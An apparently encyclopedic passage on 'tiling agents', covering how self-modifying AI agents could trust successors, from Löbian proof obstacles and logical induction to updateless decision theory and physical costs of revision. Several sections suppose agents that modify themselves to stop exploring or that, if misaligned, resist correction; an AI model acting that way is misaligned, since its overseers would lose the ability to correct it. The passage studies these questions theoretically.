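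An endless chain of agents can avoid the paradox if each agent trusts the next only about certain sentences. Fallenstein had found an infinite sequence of sound systems, S₁, S₂, S₃, ..., in which each system proves the next consistent. Unlike the tower of T systems, this sequence has no last member. In 2014 Fallenstein and Soares used it for sentences like "for every time t, the AI has not destroyed the world up to time t", where a computer could check each t by a finite calculation.

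For such sentences, consistency is enough for trust. Suppose S₂ proves that the AI never destroys the world, but the AI does so at some time t. In a computable environment, S₂ could also prove by direct calculation that the disaster happens at t, so S₂ would be inconsistent. An agent that knows S₂ is consistent can therefore believe what S₂ proves about safety. This argument doesn't apply to the sentence "somebody will press the button at some time", because no finite calculation could show it to be false. The agent therefore has no such grounds to trust its successor about the button, and cannot justify waiting.

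Despite this restriction, Fallenstein and Soares show that an agent can still compare two actions by their total discounted reward, as long as the rewards and discount factors are computable fractions. Discounting limits how much reward can come after any given time. The agent can therefore restate "this action is at least as good as the default" as the claim that, for any two finite times, the action's reward up to the first time, plus the most that could still follow, is at least the default's reward up to the second.

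The agent still can't keep the proof system it has. The workshop review describes a resulting "AI suicide problem", in which an agent with a strict safety rule prefers to destroy itself because it can't prove that it will be safe. Waterfall agents avoid this by building slightly altered versions of themselves, but they then want to rewrite themselves every time they examine their own code. Arbital's *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem* similarly asks why an agent that can't trust its own reasoning should think its continued existence valuable.

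### Parametric polymorphism

Another construction from the 2013 paper, parametric polymorphism, lets the parent and successor use the same system. A reviewer whose comments appear in a document from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, credits the idea to Fallenstein. The system contains a symbol κ, which stands for some whole number, zero or greater, that the axioms don't specify. In simplified form, its axiom of self-trust is

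if κ > 0, then □P(κ) → P(κ − 1)

for every sentence P. The system trusts its own proofs, but only after lowering κ by one.

This small reduction keeps the system sound if its other axioms are true. When κ is 0, the axiom adds nothing, so everything the system proves is true for κ = 0. When κ is 1, the axiom adds only that whatever the system proves is true for κ = 0, which the previous step showed. The same reasoning covers κ = 2, κ = 3 and so on.

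Suppose the parent takes an action only if it can prove that the world will stay safe for the next κ steps and that the successor will follow the same rule. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove. Otherwise, the parent checks the first step itself. After that, the successor acts only on proofs that the world will stay safe for κ steps, and the axiom lets the parent conclude that the world will in fact stay safe for at least κ − 1 steps. Together with the first step, that makes κ, so the parent can approve the successor. Because the proof holds for every value of κ, the world stays safe however many steps the agents take.

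The button example shows a limitation of this approach. To justify waiting, the agent would need a proof that also works when κ is 0, and in that case it can't trust its later self at all. So it presses the button now, which avoids the procrastination paradox. But it would also refuse to leave the button to a perfectly reliable successor, unless it could work out for itself that the successor would press it. The agent can delegate a goal that can be shortened one step at a time, such as staying safe, but not an open-ended task.

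*Vingean Reflection: Open Problems* describes a related oddity, which is that an agent of this kind trusts an exact copy of itself about future decisions but not about the present one. Yudkowsky objected that such an agent still wants its successors to differ from itself, and is satisfied only because the passage of time creates the difference it needs. In 2015 Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, a specialist in machine-checked proof, worked on implementing this kind of reasoning in software. According to MIRI's *New paper*, their next goal was to build toy agents that use the construction inside a proof assistant, a program that helps people write proofs and checks them.

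### Notebooks and copies

The obstacle also affects an agent's trust in its own past proofs. In an example from the workshop review, an agent short of memory proves a difficult theorem and writes it in a notebook. When it needs the result a week later, it can conclude from the entry that it once proved the theorem. But by Löb's theorem it can't go from "I proved this" to "this is true", so it has to prove the theorem again.

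The mathematician Nik Weaver suggested that the agent could act on "P is provable", or "it is provable that P is provable", just as it would act on P, without believing P itself. This makes the notebook usable but doesn't remove the original obstacle. In the review's example, an agent watches a copy of itself make a decision. The agent can prove that the copy had a proof of safety at some level of "provable that it is provable", but it can't prove which level.

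An agent may be wrong to always trust a copy of itself. One reader of the review imagined someone who reliably predicts the agent's actions and tells it, "You are about to take action a." The agent knows that it takes only safe actions, so it concludes that a is safe and takes it. The prediction therefore comes true whichever action the predictor names. The review's answer is that the agent should trust a copy only if the copy reached its decision independently, because then an agent has actually checked that the action is safe.

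### Why study agents that act only on proofs

Real agents don't decide everything by proof. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff acknowledge that logic is a poor way to represent most real environments, and Fallenstein and Soares call their assumption unrealistic. According to MIRI's summary, they defended it in 2015 on the grounds that proof appeared to be the best formal model of abstract reasoning then available.

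Yudkowsky and Herreshoff take proofs seriously mainly because risks add up over repeated modifications. Suppose an agent tests each change statistically, and each change that passes still carries an independent 0.1% chance of catastrophe. The agent's chance of making 1,000 changes without a catastrophe is then 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. A series of valid proofs adds no such risk at each step, because every conclusion is true if the axioms are. This is a good argument for proof where the axioms describe the machine accurately, and a computer chip is more predictable than most environments. But relying on proof also concentrates the risk, since one false axiom can undermine every proof that uses it.

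They also compare their work to explaining how a computer with unlimited time could play perfect chess. Such an explanation is a long way from a working chess program, but someone who can't give it is confused about the game. They admit they can't be certain the comparison holds for self-modifying AI.

A reader of their announcement objected that there might be ten billion equally plausible models of a self-improving AI, and that one could as well study the Chinese economy or a chess program that adjusts its own scoring rules. The reply was that a precise model is useful even when it is wrong, because people can state what it fails to do. For example, a design that checks each suggested action by proof doesn't carry over directly to agents that maximise expected utility, because a proven statement stays proven as an agent learns more, while a probability can fall. This justifies some exploratory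 work, but the reader also complained that other ways of reducing the risk might be a better use of the same effort, and the reply doesn't answer that.

Fallenstein and Soares gave two more specific reasons in 2014. One was that logic is a natural tool for reasoning about source code, so a self-improving AI would probably use it when it needed very high confidence in a successor's code. Recent software gives this some support. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) describes a system in which a person or a language model can propose changes to a running interpreter, the program that carries out other programs' instructions. Every proposal must come with a proof that existing programs will still give the same results, and a small trusted checker decides whether to admit it. For example, the checker admits a change that makes "(2 3 4)", previously meaningless, multiply the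 numbers to give 24, but rejects one that would double every numerical result.

The interpreter in Amin's system never has to prove that its own proofs are trustworthy, because the checker stays in place and people trust it. The system can change a checker's rules, but only if another checker one level up approves the change. Like the tower of T systems, this arrangement relies on a higher level to avoid self-endorsement. Amin leaves open which combinations of system and checker are impossible.

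Their other reason was that similar problems would probably arise without formal proofs. Paul Christiano and colleagues, including Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, had designed a system that assigns probabilities to sentences, partly to get around the Löbian obstacle. Fallenstein found that it has the procrastination paradox in almost the same form. This is good evidence that too much trust in a later self is dangerous for other kinds of agent too. The evidence that too little trust is a general problem is weaker, because Löb's theorem doesn't block agents that reason with probabilities. Demski attributes this observation to Stuart Armstrong, who made it in 2013.

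## Trusting a successor on probabilities, from 2016

An agent that reasons in probabilities can trust its later self without claiming that everything its later self believes is true. For example, it can expect that statements it later becomes 95% sure of will turn out true at least 95% of the time. This kind of trust leaves room for error, so Löb's theorem doesn't rule it out.

The agent needs probabilities for logical questions as well as for events. Whether a program will ever delete its safeguards may depend only on the program's code, and an agent that can read the code is unsure only because it hasn't finished working out the answer. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow this kind of uncertainty, because it requires B to be at least as probable as A whenever A implies B. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, so a perfect reasoner must already be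 certain of the digit.

### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) replaced this requirement with one that a computer can meet. It treats an agent's beliefs as prices in a market. A share in the sentence φ pays $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise, and its price on day n is the agent's probability for φ, written Pₙ(φ). Meanwhile, a slow process of deduction outputs theorems. The prices form a logical inductor if no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. The algorithm simulates the traders each day and sets prices close to a fixed point, so that the traders have almost nothing to gain by trading.

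Their theorem on self-trust compares day n with a later day f(n). Let S be a switch that is 0 when the later probability of φ is below p and rises gradually to 1 as that probability passes p. Then

Eₙ[1(φ) × S] ≳ p × Eₙ[S]

where Eₙ is the expected value on day n and 1(φ) is 1 if φ is true and 0 if it isn't. Dividing both sides by Eₙ[S] gives a rougher version that is easier to read:

P_now(φ, given that P_later(φ) > p) ≳ p

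Suppose the inductor assigns φ a probability of 30% today and assigns a 20% chance to that probability reaching 96% by the later day. With p = 0.95, it should assign at least 0.95 × 0.2 = 19% to the possibility that its probability reaches 96% and φ is true. A related theorem makes today's probability roughly equal to the expected later one. In the remaining 80% of cases, the expected later probability must therefore be about 13.5%, since 0.2 × 96% + 0.8 × 13.5% = 30%.

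The switch has to be gradual because of sentences like the liar. Let φ be the sentence "the inductor's later probability for φ will be below 0.5". If the inductor learned that this probability would be exactly 0.5, it should conclude that φ is false, so trust with a sharp threshold would be a mistake. If it learns only that the probability will be extremely close to 0.5, it can assign φ a probability of roughly 0.5. Garrabrant and colleagues show that the inductor's probabilities for a series of such sentences approach 0.5.

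The inductor also never becomes certain that its own axioms are consistent. If they are, then for any computable function f, its probability on day n that no proof of up to f(n) symbols leads to a contradiction approaches 1 as n grows. But its probability that no contradiction exists at all never approaches 0 or 1.

These results hold only in the limit. The sign ≳ means that any shortfall shrinks towards zero as n grows, over a series of sentences that a fast program can list. If the inductor kept breaking the rule by some fixed amount, a trader could make unlimited profits by betting against it, which the definition of an inductor forbids. The definition allows a finite number of lapses because they yield only a finite profit. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee about a particular rewrite on a particular day, and Garrabrant and colleagues say that the known bounds on how fast the errors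 shrink are poor.

### From beliefs to actions

A logical inductor assigns probabilities but doesn't make decisions. LessWrong's index *Tiling Agents* lists a June 2018 attempt to build a tiling agent from a logical inductor. The agent chooses 0 or 1 on each turn, and its utility is a computable function of its infinite series of choices, with later choices mattering less and less. The theorem is that the agent's expected gain from letting another fast algorithm choose for k turns eventually falls to zero or below.

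The main assumption is that the agent values "whatever I choose" as highly as the best specific choice it can name. This has to hold even if the agent behaved differently for up to k turns in the past.

The result covers only rival algorithms whose choices the agent can list in advance, which excludes any that respond to their surroundings or to the agent's own future probabilities. An agent that trusts only what it can simulate can't trust a smarter successor. The number k also has to stay fixed, because each extra turn of trust depends on another estimate becoming accurate, and if new estimates keep joining the list, there may never be a day when all of them are accurate. Such an agent might be sure that it would reach a distant island if it kept swimming, yet stay ashore because it doubts that it would keep swimming.

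Other obstacles would affect most designs of this kind:

- An agent gets no feedback on actions it doesn't take, and rewriting its own code is often one of these.
- If an agent forgets things, its later self may judge with less information than it has now.
- The agent has to be able to pick out, among all mathematical statements, the ones that describe its own situation.
- An environment that predicts the agent's choice and punishes exactly that choice gives the agent a reason to become something else.

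The 2018 model also leaves out anyone who responds to a prediction of what the agent will do. The decision theory in the 2025 results was designed with predictors in mind.

### Updateless decision theory

In updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, an agent follows the policy that looked best before it observed anything. The standard example is counterfactual mugging. Omega, an imaginary being that predicts people perfectly, tosses a fair coin. On heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. On tails, Omega pays the agent $100 only if the agent would have paid on heads.

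Once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses the agent $10, so an agent that acts on its updated beliefs refuses. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45 and refusing is worth nothing, so a UDT agent pays. An agent that updates would gain by rewriting itself before the toss into one that pays. *pitfalls of building udt agents* gives the usual informal argument that UDT tiles: a UDT agent already honours every commitment it would have wanted to make, so it doesn't need to modify itself.

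In March 2025, Demski, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport set out to turn this argument into theorems, which they present as preliminary sketches. They treat two versions of UDT. UDT 1.1 chooses a whole policy π at once:

choose π to maximise E(u | my policy is π)

UDT 1.0 chooses a separate action a for each observation o:

choose a to maximise E(u | I do a when I observe o)

Both use the agent's prior, meaning the probabilities it had before observing anything.

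UDT 1.0 can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent has to choose between a red and a green button twice, with its memory of the first choice erased in between. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing for a mixture. If it believes that its other choice will be red with probability r, whatever it does now, then its expected payoff is $5r for red and $10(1 − r) for green. It presses red whenever r is above two thirds, even though green both times would pay twice as much as red both times.

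UDT 1.1 avoids this trap, and its tiling theorem needs only one assumption, policy fairness, which says that two policies with the same outward behaviour have the same expected utility. Every policy that involves self-modification has a counterpart that behaves the same outwardly but involves none. For example, a robot might pretend to solder a new circuit into itself and afterwards act as if it had. No self-modifying policy can therefore be strictly better than all the others. The proof is easy because the agent settles every decision in advance, so it never has to trust a later self. Demski and his co-authors find this unsatisfying because a realistic agent has to do new thinking when it meets a new situation.

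### The theorem for UDT 1.0

UDT 1.0 leaves later decisions open. Demski and his co-authors first prove that it tiles if, whenever a policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each of that policy's actions also looks at least as good on its own. They reject this proof too, because it comes close to assuming that the agent believes its own decisions are good. Their main theorem makes five narrower assumptions:

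- **Limited self-modification.** A modification fixes the agent's response to exactly one other observation, and that response can't be another modification.
- **Fine-grained fairness.** Modifying is worth exactly as much as pretending to modify and then giving the same response anyway.
- **Faith in joint argmax.** The agent compares pairs, each made up of an action now and an action later. It expects at least as much from "whichever later action belongs to the best pair" as from the best pair it can name.
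- **Action coordination.** The agent is certain that the later action that looks best by itself also belongs to the best pair.
- **Knowledge of the decision procedure.** The agent is certain that it will choose by UDT 1.0, though it needn't know what it will choose.

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an unreviewed manuscript, identifies two further conditions that the theorem relies on but does not list. One is a coherent prior, which obeys the laws of probability even for statements about the agent's own expectations. The other is logical omniscience, which means the agent must know the exact value of its calculations, including those about what it will later calculate.

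In the proof, V(x) is the expected utility of doing x now, and V(x, y) is the expected utility of doing x now and y later. The modification m would force the later response r, and m̂ is pretending to make that modification. In the table, x stands for any action now that isn't a modification, and "max" means the highest value available.

| Step | Reason |
|---|---|
| V(m) = V(m̂, r) | Fine-grained fairness |
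| ≤ max V(x, r) | Pretending is one of the actions x |
| ≤ max V(x, y) | r is one of the later actions y |
| ≤ max V(x, the later half of the best pair) | Faith in joint argmax |
| = max V(x, whatever UDT 1.0 picks later) | Action coordination |
| = max V(x) | Knowledge of the decision procedure |

The modification is therefore worth no more than the best ordinary action, but the agent may still modify itself when the two are worth the same. This tie differs from those of the ignorant agent that Everitt and colleagues described, because V(m) includes the modification's effect on later behaviour.

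Suppose the agent will reach a fork tomorrow, where turning left is worth 6 and turning right is worth 9. Today it could build "turn right" into itself. If it expects tomorrow's choice to be worth 9, it gains nothing by doing so. If it suspects that it will miscalculate and expects only 7, the modification gains it 2. An agent that assumes joint argmax cannot suspect that it will miscalculate.

Demski and his co-authors compare the assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. They concede that this nearly breaks the Vingean principle, since the agent has to judge the value of its later actions as accurately as if it knew what they were, even though it doesn't have to know them. They expect that others can relax the limit on self-modification but not remove it. An agent can't learn from experience whether a permanent change was a good idea,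 because at any time it has seen only some of the consequences.

The theorem also doesn't improve a bad prior. Suppose the agent's prior gives a 1% chance to a strange world in which some being pays 1,000 to agents that would turn down a sure gain of 5 in the ordinary world. Under this prior, refusing the gain is worth 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 and accepting it is worth 0.99 × 5 = 4.95, so the UDT agent refuses every time, even after a lifetime of evidence that it lives in the ordinary world. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) raises a similar worry with an Omega that keeps returning with demands based on a single coin flip.

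### When parent and successor have different correlations

An agent may also want a successor that isn't updateless, because the successor's decision may be correlated with things that the agent's own decision is not. Finnveden's *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* gives an example in which Alice and Bob each choose a program to act for them. Each program can pay $1 to send the other side $10. They can choose either a program that never pays or an updateless one that reasons from the prior of whoever deploys it.

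Alice thinks there is a 50% chance that Bob will deploy his updateless program. She is almost certain that two updateless programs would act alike. But she thinks her own choice of program is no evidence about what Bob or his program will do.

If Alice deploys the updateless program, it will pay. It calculates that paying yields −1 + 0.5 × 10 = $4 and refusing yields $0, since Bob's program would then refuse as well. But if Alice expects Bob's updateless program to pay whenever he deploys it, she can expect $5 from deploying the program that never pays and $4 from deploying the updateless one, so she deploys the one that never pays.

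Finnveden assumes that Alice follows evidential decision theory, so she picks the action that would be the best news given her present beliefs. He also assumes that neither side can observe or predict the other's choice. If they could see each other's programs, deploying the updateless one would be much better. The argument seems to apply equally even if Alice follows UDT 1.0, because choosing a program and deciding whether to pay are different events in her prior, and they can have different correlations even if she never updates.

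The theorem's assumptions exclude this case. The program that never pays counts as a modification that forces "refuse" as the later response. Under Alice's prior, making this modification is worth $5. Pretending to make it and then refusing anyway is worth about $0, because her later refusal would be strong evidence that Bob's updateless program refuses too. Fine-grained fairness requires these two values to be equal, so it fails here. Policy fairness fails in the same way, so the theorem for UDT 1.1 doesn't cover the case either.

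The example shows that fairness is a strong assumption, though it doesn't refute the theorem. Fairness requires a decision to bind one's later self to have the same correlations as the later decision itself. That is plausible for a program that decides a second in advance on the same computer. It is much less plausible for a small program that decides what a vastly more capable descendant will do in a thousand years, since the descendant may be correlated mostly with other agents as advanced as itself. The assumption is therefore least plausible when the successor differs most from its parent, which is when an agent most needs a theory of trust.

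### Doing without omniscience

Demski and his co-authors would like to replace the omniscient prior with something like a logical inductor. But an inductor's early probabilities can be almost anything, because it hasn't had time to compute better ones. A UDT agent that deferred to them would be bound by arbitrary estimates.

They hope such an agent could still act on what it works out later, and illustrate this with a variant of counterfactual mugging. Omega's coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and the agent sees some practice tosses first. If, on tails, Omega asks only what the agent would have done after seeing those same tosses, the agent should use them to estimate the chance of heads, and pay if it is below 10/11. If Omega instead averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore them and pay. In both cases, UDT uses the evidence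 exactly when Omega does. An agent that treated its calculations the same way would usually act on its latest results.

To state this precisely, they need to define what counts as an observation when an agent learns by thinking. The natural candidate is the agent's complete list of probabilities, but a sentence stating this list is longer than any sentence on it. In unpublished work, Sam Eisenstat proposed extra rules for the probabilities of these very long sentences, so that adopting each day's new probabilities amounts to an ordinary update on learning what they are. Demski and his co-authors conjecture that further such rules would lead to a tiling theorem, but they don't have one yet.

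*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* claims to go further. It allows faith in joint argmax to fail by up to ε. The proof uses that assumption only once, so the error carries through without growing:

V(m) ≤ max V(x) + ε

The manuscript then adopts a learning method that Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer published in 2023, in which an agent tests claims about the rewards of its actions against the rewards it receives. If εₜ is the error in round t, the manuscript argues that the average error disappears:

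(ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_T)/T → 0 as T grows

It makes similar arguments for the errors in action coordination and in the agent's knowledge of its decision procedure.

Even if the proof is correct, an average is weak protection against irreversible changes. An agent that badly overvalued a rewrite in rounds 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on would satisfy the condition, even though one bad rewrite could ruin the agent. The manuscript also keeps fine-grained fairness, so it doesn't answer the objection about correlations. Some of its results need further assumptions about how the agent's choices in different situations depend on each other. The manuscript proposes forcing the agent to explore as one way to remove these assumptions, but as Everitt and colleagues noted, an agent may modify itself to stop exploring.

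### Payor's chocolate test

In *Working through a small tiling result* (May 2025), James Payor returned to agents that rely on proof. A program must answer questions about whether it would like some chocolate and whether it accepts a given program as its successor. Its designers want it and every later successor to say yes to the chocolate.

A program counts as good if it accepts chocolate and accepts only good successors. The obvious design accepts a successor when it finds a proof that the successor is good. The Löbian obstacle stops this program from approving a copy of itself, because it can't prove that every program with a proof of goodness is good.

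Payor redefines a good program as one that accepts chocolate and accepts only successors that can be proved good in this same sense. To approve a copy of itself, the program only has to show that if a successor can be proved good, then that successor can be proved good. This is trivially true, so the program accepts its copy.

People who trust the proof system can conclude that the whole chain of successors will accept chocolate. At each link, they infer "the next program is good" from "there is a proof that the next program is good". The program still can't make that inference itself, so the trust comes from its designers. It also rejects some harmless successors, such as one that accepts a program after proving only that there is a proof the program is good. Payor calls the fix brittle and specific to the problem, and says others had proposed the idea 13 years earlier.

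The fix works for chocolate because every program in the chain has to accept the chocolate immediately. The fix would fail for the button in the procrastination paradox, which some program has to press eventually. Suppose a program counts as good if it presses the button or hands over to a successor that is provably good. For a program that always hands over to an exact copy of itself, "if there is a proof that it is good, then it is good" follows from the definition. By Löb's theorem, the proof system then proves that the program is good, although no program in the chain ever presses the button.

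One reader asked whether a chain of successors could rely on probabilities instead, with a chance of failure that shrinks at each link. If the first link had a 0.1% chance of failing and each later link had half the chance of the one before, the total risk would stay below 0.2% no matter how long the chain became. Payor replied that the agent would first need a reason to trust the probabilities. The best-grounded probabilities he knew of came from logical induction, which guarantees only that a badly founded belief can't distort them forever.

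## Physical cost as a limit on revision, from 2018

A physical machine uses energy and time for every revision, and a bad revision may wreck it. If these demands and risks are large enough, even an agent that judges its revisions badly will make few of them. The theorems on goal preservation and trust leave these factors out (though the Gödel machine's axioms do cover the resources used in computing), so a real agent may change itself less than the theorems imply. How much these factors limit revision depends on how large they are and whether the agent can reduce them.

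### Landauer's bound

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing information must release heat. To erase a bit is to reset a memory that could hold 0 or 1 to a fixed value, whatever it held before. The least heat this can release is

kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the absolute temperature and ln 2 is about 0.69. At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, this comes to about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Some critics call the derivation circular, but measurements since 2012 have agreed with it.

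An agent that erased 10¹² bits of itself, or 125 gigabytes, would need to release only about 3 × 10⁻⁹ joules, which a one-watt bulb uses in three billionths of a second. Computers around 2012 used about a billion times the bound per operation, which raises the total to about 3 joules, or three seconds of the same bulb. Erasing a bit quickly also takes more energy than erasing it slowly. Even so, energy use on this scale would hardly deter an agent from revising itself.

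The bound also does not depend on how much a revision matters, only on whether it loses information, as in the merger of two states that Perrier's algebra did not detect. A swap of two states loses nothing, so the bound sets no physical minimum for it. The same is true of reversing the sign of a utility function, which makes an agent prefer the worst outcomes to the best but flips only one bit and can be undone by flipping it back.

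### Larger costs

Finding and testing a revision usually takes much more resources than storing it. *Hyperagents* (2026) estimates how many tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes, a self-modifying program uses. A run of 100 revisions takes about 33 million tokens for the self-modification and another 50.6 million to evaluate the results, or about 836,000 tokens per revision. Because testing uses most of the tokens, an agent under pressure to save them could test less, which would make its revisions more dangerous.

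The difficulty of a revision can depend on what the agent has already done. *Revisable by Design* (2026) considers agents whose users change the task partway through. If the agent can undo everything it has done so far, it can take up the new instructions with almost no extra work. If it has sent an email or made a payment that has settled, it has to compensate for the action or may be unable to comply at all, and a more capable model would not help. The same should hold for an agent that revises its own goal, so a goal it has long acted on should be harder to revise than one it has just adopted.

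At worst, a revision can destroy the agent. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) calls an agent mortal if it can enter states from which, by its own model of the world, it cannot continue, and from which no outside reset will rescue it. But mortality doesn't rule out risky revisions. If a rewrite would double an agent's output for the rest of its life but might destroy it at once, an agent that maximises expected output should accept the rewrite unless the chance of destruction is above one half. A danger that the agent fails to foresee also won't deter it.

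### The price of leaving a default

*Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (Ortega and Braun, 2012) includes a cost of this kind in the choice itself. The agent starts with a default policy, p₀, which gives the probability of choosing each option before deliberating. Moving away from the default has a cost, which could be time, money or energy.

They require that the cost of settling on an option depend only on its probability, that less probable options cost more, and that the costs of successive steps add up. Probabilities of successive steps multiply, so only a logarithm meets these requirements:

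cost = −(1/β) ln p

The physical example is a molecule in a box. Squeezing it into a fraction p of the volume takes work of at least −kT ln p, which is Landauer's bound when p is one half. Setting a coin, a door or a train to a given position fixes information in the same way, but takes more energy per bit. The number β accounts for these differences. A high β means that thinking takes little energy per bit, but the model does not fix the value of β.

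The agent chooses new probabilities p(x) that make the expected gain, minus the information cost, as high as possible:

Σ p(x) U(x) − (1/β) Σ p(x) ln[p(x)/p₀(x)]

Here U(x) is the gain from option x. The solution is

p(x) = p₀(x) e^(βU(x)) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose an agent has a default probability of 0.1 of revising its goal, and gains 1 from revising the goal and 0 from keeping it. At β = 1, the agent revises with probability 0.1e / (0.1e + 0.9), or about 0.23.

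| β | Chance of revising | Net value of choosing this way | Net value of revising for certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.16 | −1.30 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.54 |

When thinking takes a lot of resources, the agent mostly keeps its goal even though it would gain from revising it. A stronger default toward keeping the goal also makes revision less likely. If the default probability of revising is 0.001, the chance of revising at β = 5 falls to about 0.13, but it rises back to 0.96 if the gain is 2 instead of 1. Only a default probability of exactly zero rules out revision whatever the gain.

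The model describes a single decision, and the protection weakens when the agent decides repeatedly. If the agent at β = 1 faces the same choice ten times, with the default fixed at 0.1, it has about a 93% chance of revising at least once. If each new policy instead becomes the default for the next decision, the chance of revising rises from 0.10 to 0.23, 0.45, 0.69, 0.86 and 0.94. After five rounds it equals the chance for an agent at β = 5 making a single decision from the original default. The information costs of the five small moves add up to about 0.42, compared with 1.96 for a single move from 0.10 to 0.94. Measuring the cost from the agent's current policy therefore favours gradual drift over sudden change.

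Hyland and Albarracin (2025), in *On the Variational Costs of Changing Our Minds*, cite a similar result from real thermodynamics, that a change of belief produces entropy of at least L²/(2K), where L is the length of the path and K is the number of intermediate steps at which the system reaches equilibrium. Doubling K halves this minimum. They leave open how much such costs contribute to people's reluctance to change their minds.

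Hyland and Albarracin's own model penalises changes of belief in the same way as Ortega and Braun's, but also lets a belief be useful for reasons other than its truth, such as acceptance by a group. In simple simulations, it reproduced confirmation bias and the polarisation of attitudes, which Hyland and Albarracin regard as adaptive responses to real costs. These results also point to a risk for self-modifying agents, because a cost of revision can lead an agent to keep a mistaken belief despite the evidence against it.

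### A cost that grows with the change

A cost that rose steeply with the size of a revision could prevent large revisions, even if a flat or logarithmic cost were too weak. Buteau (2026), an independent researcher, argues in *The Explosion Afraid of Itself* that some agents would have such a cost without anyone adding it. These agents are built on active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which an agent avoids both outcomes it doesn't prefer and observations it can't predict. Such an agent lacks the resources to simulate a successor exactly, so it remains uncertain how the successor would perceive the world. Buteau calculates that the cost of this uncertainty is at least Cd² for small changes, where d measures the change in perception and C is a constant.

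A squared cost makes it even more attractive to split a change into small ones. Ten steps of size δ, each judged from where the last one ended, cost 10Cδ² in total, against 100Cδ² for one step of size 10δ. Buteau's answer is that the first agent has to foresee the whole series, and that its uncertainty about each successor depends on that successor's distance from itself. For ten steps in one direction the bound is then

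C(1² + 2² + … + 10²)δ² = 385Cδ²

This works only if the first agent looks ten steps ahead. If each successor considers only its own next step, the lower figure applies. Buteau concedes that a shorter horizon undermines the result, and expects a shorter horizon in a "desperate" agent, whose model predicts that it will fail to get what it prefers.

Desperation matters more for goals because a change in what the agent wants doesn't affect its perception. The squared cost then comes only from the worse outcomes the agent foresees, and a desperate agent may foresee better ones. In simulations of small agents with 28 to 1,738 parameters, desperation weakened the restraint by a factor of 100 to 400. The simulations measured the costs the agents foresaw but didn't test whether the agents would avoid high-cost revisions.

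Buteau says that the cost limits how fast an agent changes but doesn't prevent change, and that it opposes improvements as well as damage. A misaligned agent would therefore also resist correction. The paper's claim that alignment "once achieved, is preserved" is too strong, since it depends on a good starting goal, a long horizon and an agent that isn't desperate. Buteau adds that current deep learning lacks the architecture the theorems require.

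### Circular preferences

The difference between stopping an agent and steering it is easiest to see when the agent's preferences are circular. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) discusses someone who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, like Omohundro's traveller between three cities. In one of its examples, a dean offers such a person three employment contracts, and the person ends up with the first contract again and $60 less.

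Let A, B and C be goals that an agent can adopt, and let each switch to the preferred goal gain it 1. No utility function fits these preferences, since A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. If switching is free, the agent goes round forever. What happens otherwise depends on the cost:

- With a cost of 0.5, each switch still has a net gain of 0.5, so the agent keeps switching. After three switches it has its original goal and has spent 1.5.
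- With a cost of 1.5, each switch has a net gain of −0.5, so the agent stays where it is.

The threshold is 1, the most the agent would pay to switch. *A Simpler More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* explicitly makes the corresponding assumption that the agent would still prefer the new option after paying a small amount for it. The paper describes a scheme that also exploits agents with foresight, which might try to escape by seeing where the trades lead.

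The higher cost turns all three goals into fixed points, so the agent keeps whichever one it starts with. If the designers wanted B but the agent has C when the higher cost takes effect, it keeps C, even though it prefers B. An agent that runs out of resources also keeps whichever goal it has at that point. At a cost of 0.5 per switch, an agent that starts at A with a budget of 30 can make 60 switches and ends at A. With a budget of 30.5, it makes one more switch and ends at C, a difference due to the budget and not to the goals themselves.

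A one-off cost may also fail to stop an agent from changing its goal if the gains continue. If the new goal is worth an extra 1 per hour, the agent recovers a cost of 1.5 in ninety minutes. The cycle may not need stopping, either. *a confusion about preference orderings* points out that an agent could like a history in which it cycles through A, B and C forever, and could rationally accept the cost. Its preferences between whole histories might not be circular. The designers would then have to decide whether they objected to the spending or to the changing goal.

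### Survival as a standard

If cost can't choose between goals, survival might. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, use it to distinguish information that means something to a system from mere correlation. Their test has four steps:

1. Draw a boundary between the system and its environment, and choose a timescale and the starting probabilities for both.
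2. Let them run, and measure the system's viability, or degree of continued existence, at the end.
3. Run them again from a start in which the system's state no longer carries information about its environment, as if someone had shuffled many such systems among their surroundings.
4. Subtract the second viability from the first.

A positive difference means that the information helped the system to persist. Kolchinsky and Wolpert usually measure viability by negative entropy, which is high when the system's state stays within a small range of possibilities:

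V = Σ p(x) log p(x)

where p(x) is the probability that the system is in state x at the end.

Moving rocks between fields makes little difference to how many of them crumble within a year, so the information a rock's state carries about its field has almost no value to the rock. A hurricane moved to another stretch of warm ocean also lasts about as long as it would have otherwise. But a bird moved to a different forest after hiding food for the winter can't find its stores and is more likely to die. Information can also have negative value, as it does for a mutant bacterium that senses food and swims away from it.

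Kolchinsky and Wolpert measure how much of an agent's information matters by scrambling only part of it. In one simulation, food lies at one of five places in a row, and an agent in the middle knows which one, which takes log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. The agent can eat anything within one step of itself, so it doesn't need to distinguish the three middle places, and only about 1.37 bits affect its survival. The information raises viability by about 22.1 bits, or 9.5 times its minimum physical cost.

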